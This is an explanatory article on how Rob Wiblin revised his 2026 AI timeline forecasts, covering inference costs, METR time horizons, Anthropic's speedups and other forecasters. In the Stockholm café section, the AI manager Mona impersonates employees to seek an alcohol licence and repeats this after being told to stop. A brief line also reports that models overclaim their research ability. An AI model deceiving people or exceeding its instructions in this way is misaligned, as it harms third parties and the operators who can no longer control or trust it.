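Wiblin was much more critical of the view, which he associated with journalists and academics, that OpenAI's GPT-5 had been a massive failure, progress had more or less stopped and AI was useless anyway. He first cited the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. He said that the best available model's score had risen twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and that GPT-5 was right on the faster trend. He acknowledged that models thinking for longer probably explained much of any acceleration. He also acknowledged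 that there was little data from 2022 and 2023, so the whole record might be one straight line, which would still mean that progress on benchmarks had continued.

Benchmarks don't show whether AI is useful, so Wiblin pointed to his own daily use and to sales as evidence that it is. A group of forecasters who were optimistic about AI had, on average, predicted 2025 benchmark scores about right. But they expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30 billion. Wiblin added that the companies made money on each extra paying user, though they still had to cover the fixed costs of research and training.

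He also argued that prices fall very quickly once a model can do something. In late 2024 OpenAI spent about $4,500 per question to pass ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test that most people find easy. A year later it got the same result for $11 per question. This weakens his own argument about the cost of longer thinking, since something unaffordable one year may be cheap the next. Epoch AI made the same point in reply to Ord, estimating that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later.

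### The July correction on cost

In July Wiblin said he had to retract part of his January case. He had argued that models were improving through ever higher spending on each answer, and that AI was on course to cost more than the people it might replace. He had also said that some agents already cost about as much per hour as a software engineer.

Ord had made this argument in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, using programming tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. He divided the cost of running a model on a task by the time a person would need to do the same work. A human engineer cost $120 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could complete with a 50% success rate. Ord warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and might be several times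 too high.

Wiblin changed his mind because of a newer analysis of METR's tasks by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood found that as models took on longer tasks, the cost of completing one stayed at around 3% of what a person would cost. Ord's method gives higher figures partly because he divided a model's whole budget by the length of task it could do half the time, even though that budget also has to pay for successes on much longer tasks.

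Longer thinking need not mean worse value. An example shows why, using Ord's figure of $120 an hour for the engineer and Redwood's figure of 3% for the AI.

| Task | Engineer's cost | AI's cost | AI's cost as a share of the engineer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour task | $120 | $3.60 | 3% |
| Eight-hour task | $960 | $28.80 | 3% |
| One-hour task with ten times as much thinking | $120 | $36 | 30% |

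The AI thinks eight times as long about the eight-hour task as about the one-hour task, so it costs eight times as much. The engineer's cost rises by the same factor, so the AI is as good value as before. It becomes worse value only when it thinks ten times as long about the same one-hour task. Another tenfold increase would raise its cost to $360, three times the engineer's.

In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt argued that only a rise in cost relative to that of a person doing the same task should count as inference scaling. He suspected that most of the progress in 2025 had come from models completing larger tasks at a similar relative cost, with exceptions such as the models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

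The 3% is the cost of attempts that succeed. If half of all attempts fail and the failures cost as much, the real figure is 6% plus the cost of finding out which ones failed, which is still cheap. Wiblin cautioned that this was one analysis of one benchmark, but he no longer expected the cost of longer thinking to hold AI back much in the next few years. He also saw some room for further gains, because a company could let a model think roughly 30 times as long on something important before it cost as much as a person. Companies could make that jump only once, and it might not achieve much, since extra thinking brings diminishing returns.

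The correction does not affect Ord's finding about the first reasoning models. He compared two models on the same questions, so the longer answers did mean paying more for the same work. In January, Wiblin attributed more than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement to longer thinking. In July he recalled this less precisely, as more than half of the progress seen through 2025. The first jump may well have come from spending more on each question, and much of the later progress from doing larger tasks at the same relative cost.

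## The July 2026 revision and the evidence since

By the time Wiblin published his January episode, the pessimism it explained had already faded. In July he said the episode might be the "worst-timed thing I've ever published". Programmers had tried Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 over December, and tens of thousands reported that AI agents could finish substantial projects. In October, the programmer Andrej Karpathy had called agents slop and thought they needed another decade. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind. 80,000 Hours described the reversal in February, but warned that the new urgency was probably an overreaction too.

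### How far the forecast moved

In the episode he recorded on 3 July, Wiblin said his timelines had shortened by about a year. He said fully automated AI research and development would now shock him in 2026, but he could imagine it in 2027, and it felt plausible in 2028 if current trends lasted another two years. Because five months had also passed since January, the time remaining had shrunk by more than the year he mentioned.

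| Wiblin's description | January forecast | Months until that year | July forecast | Months until that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would shock him | 2027 | 11 | 2026 | already under way |
| Imaginable | 2028 | 23 | 2027 | 6 |
| Plausible | 2029 | 35 | 2028 | 18 |

The wait for an "imaginable" date fell by about three-quarters and the wait for a "plausible" one by about half. But Wiblin moved each description by exactly one calendar year and gave no probabilities, so a somewhat smaller or larger change in his views could have produced the same wording. In May, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a probability for nearly the same milestone. He wrote in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) that there was at least a 60% chance that AI research would need no human involvement by the end of 2028. Wiblin's "plausible" could mean a probability that high or half as high.

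Wiblin did not change the late end of his range, and still saw a very real chance of a slower course lasting until the mid-2030s. The range now started earlier, so it was also wider.

### Agents and revenue

Useful agents had arrived about a year earlier than Wiblin might have guessed, without any progress he could see on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles. He thought ordinary scaling explained it. As models improved, they became less likely to fail at any single step in a long chain, until handing over a well-specified task was quicker than doing it oneself. This could look like a breakthrough to users even if underlying progress had not sped up. For example, a hypothetical model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time, but at 99.9% per step it succeeds 90% of the time.

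Revenue also grew faster than Wiblin expected. Anthropic's revenue was growing at an annualised 8,400%, a rate that, if sustained, would make it equal to world GDP in early 2028. Wiblin stressed that such rates came from very short periods. This one covered five and a half months, during which revenue grew nearly eightfold. By May, Anthropic's annualised revenue was $47 billion.

The money matters for timelines because it pays for research and encourages investors to fund more chips. It is weaker evidence that AI will soon be able to do research alone, since customers will pay for an agent they have to supervise. The growth also slowed, and in November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed why with Paul Christiano in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

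### Anthropic's speedups and the Mythos jump

Wiblin took Anthropic's reports about its own work as another reason to expect automation sooner. Anthropic said that Claude wrote 80% of the company's merged code and that each employee shipped eight times as much code as they had 18 months earlier. Claude's success rate on harder, open-ended programming tasks had risen from 10% to about 75% in nine months. Wiblin repeated his January point that programming is only part of AI research.

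Choosing what to study is another part, and Anthropic's figures for it were less impressive. The company found that its Mythos model would have suggested a better direction in 64% of cases where its researchers believed they had gone in the wrong one, but in only 20% of cases where they thought they had chosen well. AI models also judged which direction was better, although they could see how each project had turned out.

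Mythos itself had worried him more. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, after two years of steady progress, Mythos made six months' worth of progress in three. If that pace had continued, AGI would have arrived in half the time. But two months later Anthropic announced an improved version of the model, and the pace seemed to have returned to normal, even though staff had been using Mythos heavily in their research.

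Wiblin's preferred explanation was Mythos's size. The model was rumoured to have about five times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the previous Opus models, so Anthropic may have trained a model of that size earlier than the old trend implied. He expected similar jumps every year or two, when companies could afford a new largest model, with progress returning to its usual pace in between. He admitted that two data points two months apart could not settle the matter, and said it would be a big deal if progress sped up again with Anthropic's next release.

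He counted the lower cost of longer thinking as a fifth reason for shortening his timelines, and left them unchanged after the mathematics results.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long a human professional needs to do it. It doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months since then, or eightfold a year. Wiblin had expected this, so it didn't change his forecast. The best models could often complete tasks of 12 to 24 hours, and METR no longer had tasks long enough to measure them well.

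Wiblin admitted that he had previously treated this graph as a sign that AI would soon take over AI research. He now emphasised that the tasks were mostly well-specified programming, which suits the companies' training methods best. The human professionals were also new to the code. Someone who already knew it might in some cases need only a tenth of the time, which would cut a 24-hour horizon to 2.4 hours. If the horizon doubled every four months, though, models would make up that difference in about 13 months.

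The 50% success rate is a harder problem. METR's rule of thumb is that, at this level of difficulty, models always complete a third of the tasks, sometimes complete another third and never complete the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the middle group, so they can raise the total to at most about two-thirds. A company would still need human staff for the remaining third.

### The café in Stockholm

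The only kind of evidence that made Wiblin expect AGI later was AI's still-poor performance on messy tasks, meaning open-ended work with slow or unclear feedback. On GDPval, OpenAI's collection of well-specified tasks from 44 professions, graders preferred a human's answer to the best model's less than 5% of the time. But in a simulated vending machine business, models made about $10,000, while the test's designers thought a good human player could make over $60,000.

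The company Andon Labs went further and put an AI manager called Mona in charge of a real café in Stockholm. Mona hired two baristas, managed them through Slack, and arranged electricity and broadband. It usually ordered the day's coffee and food, but sometimes it missed the deadline and the café got no delivery. It bought 120 eggs although the café couldn't cook them, and canned tomatoes for the sandwiches because fresh ones went bad. It invented a floor plan for its outdoor seating application. It also impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence and, after being told to stop, tried again under another employee's name.

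The café sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries, but its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Wiblin called the café a partial success because it operated at all, and pointed out that most new cafés run by people fail too. The balance is a poor measure of Mona's ability because there was no human manager running the same café on the same budget for comparison. The ordering mistakes are more informative, since an ordinary manager would learn to order on a schedule.

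Wiblin thought models had gone from "catastrophic failure to mere failure" at such work. He couldn't tell whether they were improving at it faster or slower than at tasks with checkable answers, because there is no common scale for comparing the two. If Andon Labs' businesses started making a profit and competing with human managers, he would take it as a sign that full AGI was close.

### Why it could still take until the mid-2030s

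In March, Paul Christiano, by then a US government employee writing in a personal capacity, had said that timelines of "1–4" years to transformative AI were consistent with existing trends. Wiblin agreed and called it "quite scary". Christiano's point was that no strong quantitative evidence ruled out such an early arrival any longer. This is a weaker claim than predicting that transformative AI would arrive by March 2030, so Wiblin could agree and still take much later dates seriously.

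First, Wiblin was unsure how many skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people, and said he had no better idea than a year earlier. It might need the insight of the very best researchers, or it might make up for being mediocre at parts of the job by working very fast and in great numbers. He also thought current training might fail to produce something essential, such as original insight or the ability to learn an unfamiliar task from a few examples.

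A related question was how much training on checkable problems improves AI at other tasks. If it helps only a little, AI could become a superhuman programmer but remain mediocre at running a small business or overseeing a research programme. Almost four years after ChatGPT's release, Wiblin knew of no published work that settled the question.

Finally, automating AI research might not speed it up much if researchers lack the chips to test their ideas. Replacing all of Anthropic's staff with AI might double the rate of progress, or multiply it by 10 or 20. One researcher told Wiblin that work that took a year during his doctorate a decade ago would now take an afternoon, yet such gains had only kept AI progress roughly constant. Unlike the other doubts, this one applies after the milestone that Wiblin dates, so full automation could come in 2028, as he imagined, with AGI still years away.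 Wiblin added that by 2030 (in January he had said 2032) AI would be using so many of the world's chips that progress would probably slow.

### Slowing down

Wiblin had been ambivalent about slowing AI and had declined to sign the 2023 pause letter, but by the end of the July episode he thought the world was nearing the point where slowing down would do more good than harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis had said they wanted the capacity for a coordinated pause, especially on the most dangerous research, in case evidence showed it was necessary. Many people inside the companies wanted more time to understand their systems, and Wiblin said "we should give them that time".

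This fits Amodei's 2017 suggestion that the hardest safety problems might be solvable only in the last couple of years before AGI, when extra time would be most useful. Someone who thinks those years may have begun has more reason to support a slowdown than someone who expects AGI in 2040. The argument still depends on companies using the time for safety and on competitors slowing down too.

### Whether research has sped up since July

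The clearest test of the Mythos question came in November, when METR published an independent study of Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported similar evidence from Epoch AI's public index, where Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

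Wiblin had said that renewed acceleration would be a big deal, and this is what it would look like. The size of the acceleration is much less certain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers can't fully check the reasoning.

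If the central estimate is right, Wiblin's lowest figure for full automation looks too low. He had imagined that replacing every employee might only double the pace, and Anthropic may have achieved most of that speedup with its employees still at work.

### Whether AI can do the research itself

Epoch AI tested research ability more directly. It asked models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026) answer the question in their title, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". They report that the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computation.

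That supports Wiblin's doubt about original insight, though it covers only one method. Epoch also chose a human idea that had already succeeded, and many human researchers with the same budget would presumably have failed to match it.

Anthropic's own figures are more impressive. According to Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the company reported in September that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. But Claude could lead a piece of work without having a new idea.

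Both findings can be right, because leading a project towards a given goal is easier than inventing a new method. The important question is how much AI research depends on new theory, and Patel argues that little of it does. AI companies mainly want methods that measurably improve training and care little about theory, so a persistent search through known ideas could achieve much of what they want. Patel quotes Ord's objection that there is "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions in mathematics, and replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without doing so.

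If Patel is right, companies could automate AI research before AI can run a café. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that current systems are still worse than people at almost everything. He also answers Cindy Wu's objection that most of the work of building AGI lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model can pursue without cheating. Patel points to existing measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. He adds that earlier advances spread widely. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation. This does not fully answer Wu, because a model can get better at predicting text without getting better at planning a year's research.

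### Messy work since July

In Epoch AI's first attempt to automate its own office work, researcher Anson Ho gave AI some of the tasks in his job, and it failed all of them. Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported on a larger set of tasks than Ho's, including graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models scored 65% on average by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. Models that good would be a great help to an employee, but they fall well short of replacing one. Because the later test covered more tasks, the two results give only a rough idea of how fast AI is improving at such work. They don't show whether AI's skill at this work is catching up with its skill at checkable tasks.

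### How other forecasters have moved

The dates Wiblin gave in July are his latest known forecast, and they predate all of this evidence. Several people he had cited have since shifted their timelines further than he did.

Christiano told Patel in November that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. By superintelligence he meant systems much better than people at almost everything, a higher bar than the transformative AI he wrote about in March. He also wanted the companies to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft.

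Patel's views changed more. Wiblin had named Patel's interviews as the main source of the industry's pessimism in late 2025. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030, and thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years or even months.

The *AI 2027* forecasters responded to METR's report within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, which is close to Wiblin's milestone. Only in August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of reaching it before 2029. Their new forecast relies heavily on METR's central estimate and would be much harder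 to defend if the true speedup were nearer 1.4 than 2.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction but worried that some people were overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. However, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions and found that AI experts, superforecasters and Todd himself, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had mostly underestimated progress.

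Large disagreements remain. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. His two estimates are consistent if the probability is spread over many years, as Ord recommends in *Broad timelines*, an essay Wiblin included in his July show notes. Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to settle on a date, so people should prepare for AI that comes very soon and also do work that will be useful only if it comes late.
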